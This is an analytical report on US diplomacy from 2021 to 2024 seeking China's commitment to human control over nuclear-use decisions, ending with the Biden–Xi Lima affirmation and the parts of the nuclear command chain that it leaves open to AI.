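In statements to Congress, commanders and agency heads speak for the government, while outside experts speak for themselves, even when they appear before an official body such as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the commission to study the relationship with China, and the commission may use the experts' testimony in its own findings.

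The Washington Times cites testimony to "a congressional China commission" between Chhabra's remarks and a passage on the White House's plans, without naming the witness. The witness predicted that AI would process large volumes of sensor data to track mobile missiles on land and submarines at sea, especially in combination with quantum sensors. Because of where the testimony appears, readers could mistake it for a US finding about Chinese nuclear command.

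The prediction is about finding weapons. It is relevant to the pressure Chinese leaders would feel to launch on warning if American AI could track their mobile missiles, but it does not address how China would decide to launch.

Officials have testified more about the size of China's forces. In February 2024 Cotton told Congress that the expansion of China's arsenal was "breathtaking". His March 2025 testimony on AI was about American nuclear command. Neither statement is an official finding about Chinese AI.

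### Chinese expert writing

Chinese experts' writing on AI in nuclear warning gives a more detailed picture than any US official has. Some of the writers whom Richter and Tom studied want AI to help with early warning, but the PLA's newspaper has published a warning against automated retaliation.

These positions are compatible. An engineer who worries about false alarms has good reason to want better software and to keep that software from launching anything. Together, the writings suggest interest in using AI for sensing and assessment, but caution about using it in the launch decision. US officials say much the same about their own system.

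Chinese expert writing is weak evidence of Chinese policy. The experts who publish may never have seen the real procedures for a nuclear alert. They also have their own reasons to promote AI, since it is a national priority and attracts funding. The documents that would settle the question are secret. The Department of War notes that China's military strategic guidelines, which set out what the PLA should prepare for and how, are "not publicly available".

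Official doctrine also changes slowly. The PLA issued one generation of operational doctrine in 1999 and did not begin the next until November 2020. Chinese officers and academics complained about the delay. A journal article about AI can therefore appear many years before any order to use it, or lead to no order at all.

In two cases in the 2024 report, Chinese interest eventually became a programme. Chinese academics wrote about anti-satellite weapons as early as 1971, largely in reviews of foreign publications, and China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007. China considered launch on warning in the 1970s and 1980s, and the Department of Defense described the PLA as still working to implement it in the 2020s. Both cases are reasons to take the writing on AI seriously as an early sign, but they aren't a representative sample, because ideas that the PLA discussed and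 dropped rarely appear in a Pentagon report. AI might be adopted faster than anti-satellite weapons or launch on warning, since installing software doesn't require a new rocket or silo.

The reassuring evidence calls for the same caution, because the phrase "manned C2 organs" also rests on PLA writings. Anyone who dismisses a Chinese paper on automated warning for being only a paper cannot treat that phrase as proof that people are in charge.

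The Pentagon makes a stronger case that China wants low-yield nuclear weapons than that it wants AI in early warning or in decisions on nuclear use. The 2024 edition cites Chinese strategists who called for low-yield weapons, a 2017 defence industry publication indicating that China had developed one, commentary in official media, and the DF-26, a fielded missile accurate enough to carry one. Even so, the Department of Defense says only that China "probably seeks" the capability. Chinese experts have written comparably about AI in early warning, but the Pentagon has not identified such a system. Most of the Chinese expert writing about letting AI decide on nuclear use opposes it.

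## How Washington sought a Chinese commitment, 2021 to 2024

US officials admitted they did not know how China's missile forces would use AI in a crisis, but they could still ask Beijing for a promise. They publicly pledged that humans would control American nuclear decisions, got Britain and France to pledge the same, and then asked China and Russia to match them. The pledge described what the United States already did, so it required little of Washington and offered Beijing very little in return.

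### The 2021 recommendation

The plan to ask China goes back to the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission advised the government to state clearly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to repeat this in the next Nuclear Posture Review, and to "actively press" Russia and China to do the same. The President already had to authorise any nuclear use explicitly, so the commission was asking the government to announce an existing policy.

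The commission wanted to exclude AI only from authorising the use of nuclear weapons. In a footnote, it accepted that AI should help with early warning, launch detection and combining sensor data, partly because this could expose false alarms.

The commission conceded that nobody could verify such promises, but thought they could still be stabilising. In its view the nuclear powers face "a classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each has less reason to build a risky automated system if it is confident that the others are not building one. This is more precisely an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and automates only out of fear. An unverified promise can help in such a game if the other side believes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance changes nothing, because each side does better by automating regardless of what the other does.

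The value of a US promise of human control depends on what China fears. Some Chinese researchers worry that AI will speed up American nuclear decisions, as La Nouvelle Tribune reported, and the promise could reassure them a little. But they also fear that American AI could help destroy China's missiles, which a promise about who authorises a US launch does not address.

NSCAI also doubted that a political agreement could sway leaders who might automate launch because they trust machines more than the people who would carry out their orders. The commission still saw some use in offering one, since a refusal would show that the other country was behaving irresponsibly. So the request was partly a way to put pressure on Beijing from the start.

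The commission also wanted a regular strategic dialogue with China, which had resisted one for nearly a decade. It saw AI as a possible way to start one because Chinese experts had been active in unofficial talks on the safety of military systems. In 2024, China did send officials to talks on AI, while declining to continue talks on nuclear arms.

### From a "weird" idea to US policy

McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he was at the White House in mid-2021, he suggested a statement that the United States would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. He remembers Pentagon officials responding, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" In his account, the sentence got into the posture review almost because the Pentagon had more important things to argue about. Vaddi remembers similar indifference among nuclear specialists, who were busy with delayed modernisation programmes and how many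 weapons the country needed.

Two people who are proud of the policy gave these recollections several years later. If the recollections are accurate, the Pentagon did not adopt the pledge in response to intelligence about a Chinese automated system. McGuire says the plan from early on was to get a commitment from China as well.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* committed the government to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's nuclear decisions. The sentence does not mention AI. It comes at the end of a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised use, after assurances that US missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that the President would have time to deliberate. The commitment is also broader than the commission's proposal, which covered only the authorisation.

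On the same page, the department wrote that it had made little progress with China on strategic dialogue and crisis management despite consistent efforts. Elsewhere in the review it rejected a no-first-use policy for the United States because of an "unacceptable level of risk" from rivals' non-nuclear weapons. That decision mattered later because China asked for no first use.

### Who pledged first

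Vaddi describes the US pledge as the first by any of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and says Britain and France adopted versions later in 2022, but the pledges were not published in that order.

| Date in 2022 | Government | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| 29 July | France, Britain and the United States | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
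| 27 October | United States | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to the President's decisions |

The British wording comes from the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence*, a 2022 blog post by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, confirms that the Ministry of Defence published the strategy on 15 June. Britain also strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make similar commitments, and did so before Washington had pledged anything in public.

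The United States and France both made their first public pledges in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper they submitted with the United Kingdom to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in August 2022. The Pentagon did not publish its posture review until 27 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022).

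Vaddi could still be right about who decided first. The Pentagon held back the public version of the review for nearly seven months (Kimball, 2022, *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals*), so a classified version existed by about the end of March. If that version already contained the sentence, the US government adopted the policy before Britain announced its own. This seems likely, since McGuire had proposed it the previous summer, but the classified text is not public.

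In the working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States listed human control among the measures that they thought the conference could endorse. This was also an invitation to China, as a member of the treaty, though it was not directed at Beijing in particular. The setting was unpromising for an agreement among all five nuclear powers, because in the same paper the three governments condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions".

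### The clause that disappeared in 2023

The United States appealed to a wider group of states on 16 February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. It released a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding guidelines that any state could endorse. This first version included the nuclear clause. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the clause, which is nearly identical to the one in the 2022 working paper but has "States should" in place of "we will".

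*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) reports that no other country publicly signed the February text. The United States then negotiated a new version, which it released in November 2023 with about 30 endorsing states. This version dropped the nuclear clause, and its full text does not mention nuclear weapons (AGORA, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, 2023).

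The reason was the signatories' own objections, not China. Depp explains that many of them did not want to agree to limits on how states control nuclear weapons, because they felt that this would legitimise the weapons. Washington had sought support from as many countries as possible, so it was asking governments that mostly have no nuclear weapons and object to them to endorse a rule for nuclear powers.

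Some of the remaining text could still apply to nuclear systems. Endorsing states accept that senior officials should oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications". *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), written by a Pentagon official who helped develop the text and by a military lawyer, explains that "military AI capabilities" include decision-support systems as well as weapons. An AI tool that prepared nuclear options would seem to fall under that language. But oversight of how a military develops a tool does not require a person to make the decision.

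By spring 2024, 54 countries had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. Signing it would no longer have committed China to anything specific on nuclear command, because the clause on that subject had been removed. Depp thought the United States should raise the clause at the regular meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states, the P5.

### Two meetings in November 2023

On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, met her Chinese counterpart, Sun Xiaobo, in Washington for the first US-China arms control consultations in several years. The US side made three proposals, none of which concerned human control of nuclear decisions. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu 2024) lists them as advance notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline, and measures to avoid dangerous encounters in space.

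Stewart described the meeting in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, an interview with Arms Control Today from 4 April 2024. She said the Chinese asked questions but made no proposals, could not answer many of her questions, and had not taken up the American proposals since. China already has a launch notification agreement with Russia, so it does not object to that measure in principle. It probably objected to making such an agreement with the United States, or to doing so at that time.

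Nine days after the consultations, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI risk and safety, which gave Washington a second channel to Beijing, separate from arms control. Biden did not get a commitment from Xi on nuclear command at Woodside, and it is unclear from public accounts whether he asked for one.

### Dean's appeal of 2 May 2024

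Paul Dean, the second-ranking official in Stewart's bureau, made the most explicit public request in an online press briefing on 2 May 2024. A week earlier in Beijing, Secretary of State Antony Blinken had discussed AI risks with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and the two governments had agreed to hold their first talks on AI.

Dean said the United States had made a clear commitment that only a human would decide on nuclear use. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he said, in remarks that Fox News reported. He said Washington had made this commitment publicly with Britain and France and would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

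Dean was asking for less than the three allies had promised. Their 2022 text covers every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision, while he mentioned only the decision, though he may have been summarising for reporters. China could have met the request as he worded it without accepting any rule about early warning or the transmission of orders. The Biden–Xi affirmation that November also covered only the decision.

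Dean also suggested the P5 as a venue, saying a joint statement would be "very welcome in a P5 context", according to a Reuters report carried by The News International, *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. Depp had recommended something close to this in March. But the P5 process was weak. Stewart had said a month earlier that the five were meeting only at expert level, with Russia in the chair, and that the United States was pushing for more substance. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a US group that campaigns on AI risk, noted that an official P5 dialogue on nuclear risk reduction did not cover AI and nuclear weapons.

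China's defence ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Liang and Kuramitsu report no Chinese answer to the appeal. We can infer little from this, because governments often prefer not to answer demands that other governments make through the press, and Beijing was about to meet the Americans in private.

### Geneva, 14 May

US and Chinese officials held their AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The day before, a US spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority. In its summary on 15 May, the National Security Council said that the two sides had discussed their approaches to AI safety and risk management, and that the United States had raised concerns about China's "misuse" of AI. Liang and Kuramitsu's description of the summary does not mention nuclear weapons.

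The request became public the following month, when Chhabra disclosed that China had rejected the American position. His account is compatible with the summary, since a government that is refused in the first meeting of a new channel has good reason to omit the refusal from its summary, especially if it intends to ask again.

China's reported reason for refusing was that even discussing such systems would undermine deterrence. This account comes from the American side and leaves the exact wording of the request unclear. Beijing may have rejected the full 2022 formula, which included "informing and executing", or the simpler one Dean had used twelve days earlier. If it rejected the full formula, it had not necessarily refused what it accepted in November.

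A week after the Geneva talks, a commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, treated them as a basis for further work and urged both governments to make human control of AI a joint priority. Outsiders could not yet know that the nuclear request had failed, because Chhabra had not disclosed it.

### Jenkins's testimony and the suspended consultations

On 15 May, the day after the Geneva meeting, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that China had "declined a follow-on meeting" to the separate November consultations and had given no substantive response to the US proposals. She promised to "increase diplomatic pressure" on Beijing to be more open about its nuclear forces.

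News reports have sometimes treated these two refusals as one. Jenkins's complaint was about launch notifications, a hotline and space, so it is not evidence of China's position on AI. Chhabra was speaking about AI and nuclear launch decisions.

The Pentagon writes that China suspended arms control consultations in April 2024, but China did not announce this publicly until 17 July, when foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian told reporters that China had decided to hold off on discussing a new round. He blamed US arms sales to Taiwan.

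In her interview on 4 April, Stewart still spoke of a next meeting as something to be arranged. She said there was support "at the highest level" for further conversation, and pointed to the official account of a recent telephone call between Biden and Xi. If China stopped the process in April, it probably did so after the interview. Jenkins's testimony shows that China had declined another meeting by 15 May.

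Most likely, both dates are right and refer to different events. China probably stopped engaging in April, or told US officials privately that month that it would not schedule another round, and then announced its decision in July. However, Jenkins did not call it a suspension in May. Only one round had been held, and declining to set a date for another is milder than suspending a process, so the Pentagon may have applied the stronger word to April in hindsight.

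Lin gave the Taiwan arms sales as the reason in July, but they may not have been the reason in April. China had shown little interest in the American proposals since November, and it may have chosen this explanation after losing interest. But Beijing may have raised Taiwan privately in April.

China had closed the arms control channel, but other contacts continued, and it was still willing to discuss nuclear matters at a higher level. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin met his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in Singapore on 31 May, and US officials said nuclear weapons were on the agenda.

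### Seoul, September 2024

The clause that the United States had dropped from its declaration returned at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. South Korea hosted the summit with Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya. The summit's Blueprint for Action, which is not legally binding, repeats the language on human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. SIPRI (2025) traces this approach from the 2022 working paper through the 2023 declaration to Seoul, though the United States removed the clause from the declaration in November 2023.

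About 60 countries backed the blueprint, including the United States, Britain and France. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and had signed none of the earlier texts, also endorsed it. The reluctance of non-nuclear states had evidently not kept the clause out of every text.

China took part in the summit but did not sign its blueprint. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an Agence France-Presse report, became a common source for the claim that Beijing had rejected human control. Its headline goes further than its text. The blueprint has no legal force and sets out no penalties, so it is not a ban. It also covers military AI as a whole, including international law and the need for "human-centric" applications, and a government could decline to sign over any of these. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately comment.

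China's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence about its view of the nuclear clause, but somewhat better evidence about the method of seeking support at international meetings. Washington and its allies had now presented nearly the same wording at the treaty conference, in The Hague and in Seoul. They had gained many supporters, but not China or Russia, the two countries the White House most wanted. The hosts had not invited Russia.

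### China's reasons for declining

Beijing gave its reasons mostly when answering American complaints about its arsenal and arms control, and seldom when answering the question about AI.

China responded mainly by promoting no first use. In February 2024, Sun presented a Chinese proposal for nuclear states to agree not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. In May, Xi said in the French newspaper Le Figaro that no country should use nuclear weapons or fight a nuclear war. In Beijing's view, a state that promises never to start a nuclear war has already made a more important commitment than one about who or what decides to use nuclear weapons.

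Stewart doubted China's promise of no first use. She asked how it fitted with China's build-up and its work on launch on warning, which China had said in 2019 it did not need and which would be inconsistent with no first use. She also asked how a country could have such a policy "if you just declare it". Jenkins told senators that she knew of the Chinese proposal, but that US agencies would have to discuss it.

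The American position is somewhat inconsistent. Like China's no-first-use pledge, the human-control pledge is only a declaration, and the commission that proposed it had said that nobody could verify it. China could fairly ask why it should value that promise when Washington dismissed China's. The best answer is that China's satellites, radars and loaded silos give analysts a reason to question its restraint, whereas no comparable public evidence suggests that the United States plans to let a machine decide on nuclear use. Even so, each government was offering a promise that constrained it little and asking for one that the other did not want to give. The United States had rejected no first use in the same document that contained its human-control pledge.

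China argues that the countries with by far the largest arsenals should cut first and should not expect a smaller power to join them in talks or make its forces more transparent. RSIS cites January 2024 estimates of 3,708 US warheads and about 500 Chinese ones, a ratio of more than seven to one. A smaller force also depends more on secrecy to survive an attack. Stewart described the resulting disagreement as fundamental, because Washington sees transparency as stabilising.

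This is a serious objection to giving notice of launches or explaining how an alert reaches the leadership. It is a much weaker objection to a single sentence about human control, from which the Pentagon would learn nothing about where China's missiles are. It is stronger if that sentence is only a first step and American officials then ask how China puts it into practice. The reason China reportedly gave in Geneva fits that worry.

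The objection over Taiwan differed from the other reasons because no change to a nuclear text could resolve it. Beijing tied the consultations to US arms sales, which made them part of the wider relationship. It could withhold them when Washington did something it disliked and resume them when relations improved. A statement on human control was easier to separate from these disputes, and Xi agreed to one two months after Seoul. He could do so without reopening the consultations, disclosing anything about his forces or dropping his objections over Taiwan.

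## What Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024

Two months after declining to sign the Seoul blueprint, China published a much shorter statement on human control of nuclear decisions. Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They talked for about 90 minutes in their last meeting before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Each government then published its own readout.

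### The sentence in English and Chinese

In *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the White House wrote that Biden and Xi had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same words for that need in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), but wrote that the two presidents "stressed" it.

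The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" seems to come from the translation. The Chinese-language account, by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, has no word for "stressed" in this passage. Its one long sentence on AI governance ends with the clause 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control". The word for "affirmed" comes earlier in that sentence, before a clause on international cooperation, and it is unclear whether it also applies to the nuclear clause. Grammatically, the Chinese could also mean that the two countries should keep to a decision to have humans control nuclear use, but the ministry's English version rules that out.

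Neither government's English sentence about human control mentions AI. The American readout connects the two by placing the sentence between one about the risks of AI and one about military AI. The connection is closer in Chinese, where the nuclear clause is part of a sentence about AI governance. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short English news item, made the connection explicit by adding "instead of AI" after "human control". Neither government's readout includes "instead of AI". Taken literally, the sentence is slightly broader without that phrase, since it would also exclude a simple automatic trigger that used no AI.

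The two readouts differ more in the surrounding text than in the sentence itself. According to the White House, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed prudence in developing military AI. China's readout omits these points and keeps only the milder language about international cooperation and AI "for good for all".

About three and a half hours later, going by the timestamps, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a longer account from its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). It includes the passages on AI risk and military AI, and it uses "affirmed" for the nuclear sentence. Comparing only the first two documents could therefore give the false impression that Beijing had accepted the nuclear sentence but rejected the language on AI risk.

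| Text | Verb in the nuclear sentence | AI risk and safety | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "affirmed" | Included | Included |
| Chinese readout, in Chinese (Han and Yang) | None of its own ("should maintain") | Left out | Left out |
| Chinese readout, in English (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | "stressed" | Left out | Left out |
| Xinhua news item | "stressed", with "instead of AI" added | Left out | Left out |
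| Spokesperson's overview (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | "affirmed" | Included | Included |

The remaining differences between the American readout and the spokesperson's overview seem to come from separate translations. The White House wrote "improve AI safety", while the Chinese ministry wrote "make AI safer". On military AI, the White House called for a prudent and responsible "manner" and the ministry for such an "attitude". Only the nuclear wording matches exactly, which suggests that negotiators had agreed on the English text of that sentence beforehand. Why China's first readout was shorter is unclear. The ministry may have cut it for length, or it may have added the missing passages after seeing the American version.

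The governments also gave the sentence different prominence. The White House put its paragraph on AI in the middle of the readout, before the disputes over Ukraine, Taiwan and trade. In China's readout, the sentence comes near the end, after Xi's seven lessons from the previous four years and his four "red lines" for Washington. The spokesperson's overview puts it before the disputes, in a list of the meeting's "common understandings".

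Elsewhere the two governments described the same conversation differently. The White House reported that Biden had raised deep concerns about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. China's ministry dismissed the accusation as irrational and unsupported by evidence. The ministry also reported Biden as saying that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", a phrase the White House left out. Each side evidently felt free to write what suited it, so their use of the same words about nuclear weapons is significant.

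### Narrower than the American pledge

The US government had made its own pledge two years earlier, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. That pledge covers presidential decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment" and all actions critical to informing and executing them. Vaddi read it out on ChinaTalk and called the Lima statement "much simpler, less expansive".

| | 2022 US pledge | Lima affirmation |
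|---|---|---|
| Who must be human | A person "in the loop", with the President deciding | Whoever controls the decision, with no office named |
| Acts covered | All actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Steps that inform the decision | Included, if critical | Not mentioned |
| Steps that carry it out | Included, if critical | Not mentioned |
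| Ending nuclear use | Included | Not mentioned |

The Lima text is narrower than the American pledge in every row but the first. For example, the American pledge, unlike the Lima sentence, would require a person to take part when a program merges satellite and radar data and alerts commanders that an attack is under way, because that warning is critical to informing the President.

The Lima text refers only to a decision to use nuclear weapons, and leaving out the decision to stop could matter once a war had begun. A president who wanted to stop after a limited exchange would need reliable reports of what had happened and a way to reach crews still preparing to fire. The 2022 American pledge keeps a person in those steps. One could argue that a decision to stop is also a decision about use, but the American pledge lists the two separately.

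The Lima wording could be stricter than the American pledge in one respect, because a person who approves whatever a machine recommends is still in the loop but arguably has little control. Neither government defined "human control", however, so this advantage is only in the wording. It is also small, because the American pledge already assumes that the President makes the decision.

The wording also differs. In 2022 the United States wrote that it "will maintain" a human in the loop, which is a promise about its own conduct. The leaders in Lima affirmed a "need", which is closer to a shared opinion about what should happen.

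The sentence affirmed in Lima was new for China, which had not matched the US pledge when American officials asked it to. The US pledge already went further, so the sentence required nothing new of Washington.

No official has publicly explained why the text is so short. China may have refused anything longer, but Dean's appeal in May 2024 was just as narrow, so Washington may already have been willing to settle for a narrow text. By McGuire's standard, the United States gave up little, because the decision to use nuclear weapons is the step he wanted to protect.

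### Whether it counts as an agreement

The affirmation exists only as matching sentences in each government's own documents. Biden and Xi signed nothing and issued no joint text. By contrast, the leaders of all five recognised nuclear-weapon states had issued a joint statement in January 2022, though it was not binding either. According to the U.S. Defense Department's summary in the posture review, they agreed that no country could win a nuclear war or should ever fight one, and that nuclear arms were for defence and deterrence.

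The two governments have no joint text, so they have no authoritative version to consult if they disagree about a word. A treaty would normally settle which language versions count. China has published one English text with "stressed", another with "affirmed", and a Chinese text where neither verb is clearly attached to the nuclear clause.

The readouts also lack most of what would make a commitment enforceable. They define none of the important terms, provide for no inspections or exchange of information, and don't require either government to explain how it keeps humans in control. They set no start date, end date or withdrawal procedure, and they name no body to discuss complaints. Nothing in either text suggests that the governments meant to create a legal obligation.

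The affirmation's force is therefore political. If evidence emerged that China had automated its launch decision, the United States could quote the Chinese foreign ministry's own account of what Xi had said, which would embarrass Beijing more than an American document would. But someone would first have to discover the automation, and the affirmation includes no means of verification. Beijing also has no way to check whether the United States is keeping its side.

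US officials have described the result in different terms. Sullivan, the national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that it would be "stated as an agreement in our readout today", but the White House readout used "affirmed". The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used "agreed" for keeping up communication and coordinating economic policy, but not in the nuclear sentence.

Vaddi told ChinaTalk, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." He still considers the matching sentences a win and thinks they show that both countries "share the same intent". In the same answer, he referred to a "joint statement" about keeping "a human in the loop", but there was no joint statement, and neither readout uses that phrase.

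Sullivan and Vaddi do not disagree about any fact. Biden and Xi reached an agreement if that means endorsing the same proposition, but not if it requires making commitments to each other. "Parallel statements" is probably the most accurate description. Vaddi's conclusion about shared intent goes a step beyond the evidence, because two governments can publish the same principle without planning to follow it.

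Some press coverage overstated the text. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the leaders agreed neither nation "would turn over control of nuclear weapons" to AI programmes. This turns a statement of need into a promise and broadens it from one decision to control of the weapons in general. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, wrote that humans would make any decisions to "deploy" nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence does not cover deployment, which in nuclear policy usually means putting a weapon in position, as China does whenever it loads a missile into a silo.

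### Sullivan's briefing

Sullivan spoke to reporters in Lima before they had the readout, and his remarks are the fullest official explanation of what the administration thought it had achieved. In the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he calls the affirmation an important step on both AI safety and nuclear risk.

When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he was not claiming that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and added, "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that." The affirmation was therefore not a response to a known Chinese or American plan. This fits the Pentagon's public reports, which describe no such plan, and McGuire's recollection that Pentagon officials found the idea of a pledge odd in 2021. Sullivan's denial is fairly credible because, as the national security adviser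 with a result to defend, he could have made that result look more important by playing up the danger.

Sullivan did describe a longer-term, more general risk, which was that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI had been unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. He called human control a straightforward proposition and a good place to start, and said the two governments could build from there. On this account, the sentence was valuable partly because it was easy to accept. Washington wanted to show that the two governments could agree on something about nuclear weapons after a year in which China had declined further arms control consultations.

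A reporter then asked Sullivan whether his phrase "nuclear risk reduction" meant arms control. Sullivan said arms control is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. The distinction was useful in dealing with Beijing, which objected to discussing the size of its arsenal as long as the American one was several times larger. A statement about who controls the decision to use nuclear weapons does not address arsenal size. Sullivan avoided predicting further steps, which he said would be up to China.

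Sullivan said much less about how the two sides had reached the agreement. One reporter noted that China had declined to sign the Seoul text two months earlier and asked whether Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan said he could not speak to China's decision-making. When the reporter replied that the White House had obviously negotiated the sentence in advance, Sullivan did not dispute it. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said, referring to the leaders' meeting a year before. "We had this agreement today," he added, and left the reporters to "fill in the gaps".

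*Dawn*, a Pakistani newspaper, carried a report that China's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request about the affirmation, although the official Chinese summary echoed the American point.

The last question on the subject was whether Sullivan had any assurances that the incoming Trump administration would carry the affirmation forward. "No, obviously not," he said, adding that new administrations make their own decisions. Biden would be out of office in two months, while Xi would still be in power and answerable for what his ministry had published.

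### Was it the first time?

Sullivan told reporters that it was the first time the United States and China had made this statement. The German broadcaster DW also called it the first such statement by the two countries. The US public broadcaster NPR reported in *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (NHPR, 2024) that it was the first time China had made the statement at all.

The United States and China had almost certainly never made this statement together before November 2024. Sullivan confirmed that they had no such text at Woodside in November 2023, and China rejected the American position in Geneva the following May. The United States had clearly made the commitment on its own before, in its broader 2022 pledge.

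The claim that China had never said it before is harder to establish. The reporters may well have relied on Sullivan, so their several stories may amount to one source. A Chinese diplomat or ministry could have said something similar earlier, in Chinese and at a lower level, without the American press noticing.

Still, the best-known earlier Chinese statements are consistent with the claim. The five leaders' statement of January 2022, China's no-first-use proposal of February 2024 and Xi's words in Le Figaro that May all addressed whether a state should use nuclear weapons, not whether a human or a machine should decide. When other governments raised human control with China directly, it did not accept their texts. Most recently, it refused to sign the Seoul blueprint, Fortune reported.

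The idea of keeping humans in the loop was already present in China before Lima. An expert warned against automated retaliation in the PLA Daily in 2021, and a 2024 study of the five nuclear-weapon states found that all of them accepted the idea. The Lima statement carried more weight because the foreign ministry attributed it to Xi, who commands the forces that would carry out a launch, whereas an expert's view in a military newspaper can be ignored or contradicted. Xinhua also published the statement in Chinese for domestic readers.

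After 16 November 2024, it was no longer accurate to say that China refused to endorse human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "maintain" also implies that humans already controlled that decision in both countries. This implication is probably the closest Xi's government had come to saying publicly that it had no automatic launch system, but it rests on one verb, and China offered no evidence for it.

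It is less clear that China had changed its mind. The Lima sentence covered much less than the Seoul blueprint and came from a private negotiation with the United States, so China could have objected to the blueprint and accepted the Lima sentence without changing its view of who should decide on nuclear use. The United States accepted a sentence that left out most of what it had promised with Britain and France in 2022. Both governments probably compromised, but neither has said how much.

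## What the affirmation left open

The affirmation Biden and Xi made in Lima applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either government could use AI in most of its nuclear command chain without contradicting it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025) points out that a military can add AI around that decision in many ways while keeping people in the process.

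### The sentence applied to each step

| Step | Coverage | What a government could still let AI do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Untouched | Detect launches and tell warheads from decoys |
| Assessment of the warning | Untouched | Merge sensor data and judge whether an alert is real |
| Preparation of options | Untouched, or arguably covered if software leaves the leader only one option | Rank targets and responses |
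| Employment decision | Covered | Recommend a decision to the person who makes it |
| Transmission and launch | Arguably covered if a system could launch without an order | Compose and route an order that a person has given |

If software delivers a president's order to a silo, the president has still made the decision. A system that could launch without an order would in effect make the decision itself, so the affirmation arguably rules it out. Similarly, a leader has decided only in a formal sense if the software presents a single course of action and there is no time to consider another.

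The table assumes a narrow meaning of "control", which requires only that a person give the order. A broader meaning would also require that person to understand the information and have a realistic chance to refuse. The sentence would then cover assessment and options too, because software that misled a leader about an attack would take away his control. Neither government has said which meaning it intends. On a Lawfare podcast, the journalist Joshua Keating asked what it means to have a human in the loop if that person gets all their information from AI.

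### Software that judges warnings and ranks options

Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how early warning systems process, verify and present information. Presentation matters because leaders in a crisis would mostly see summaries, and a summary can omit the doubts of the analysts who checked the data.

The Jamestown Foundation reports that some Chinese scholars expect AI to suggest responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats. A program might rank an immediate counterstrike first and waiting last, and the leader might take the first option. That ranking would depend on how engineers, perhaps years earlier, weighed the danger of losing the silos against that of a false alarm. The leader may never have heard of that choice, and the Lima sentence doesn't require anyone to tell him.

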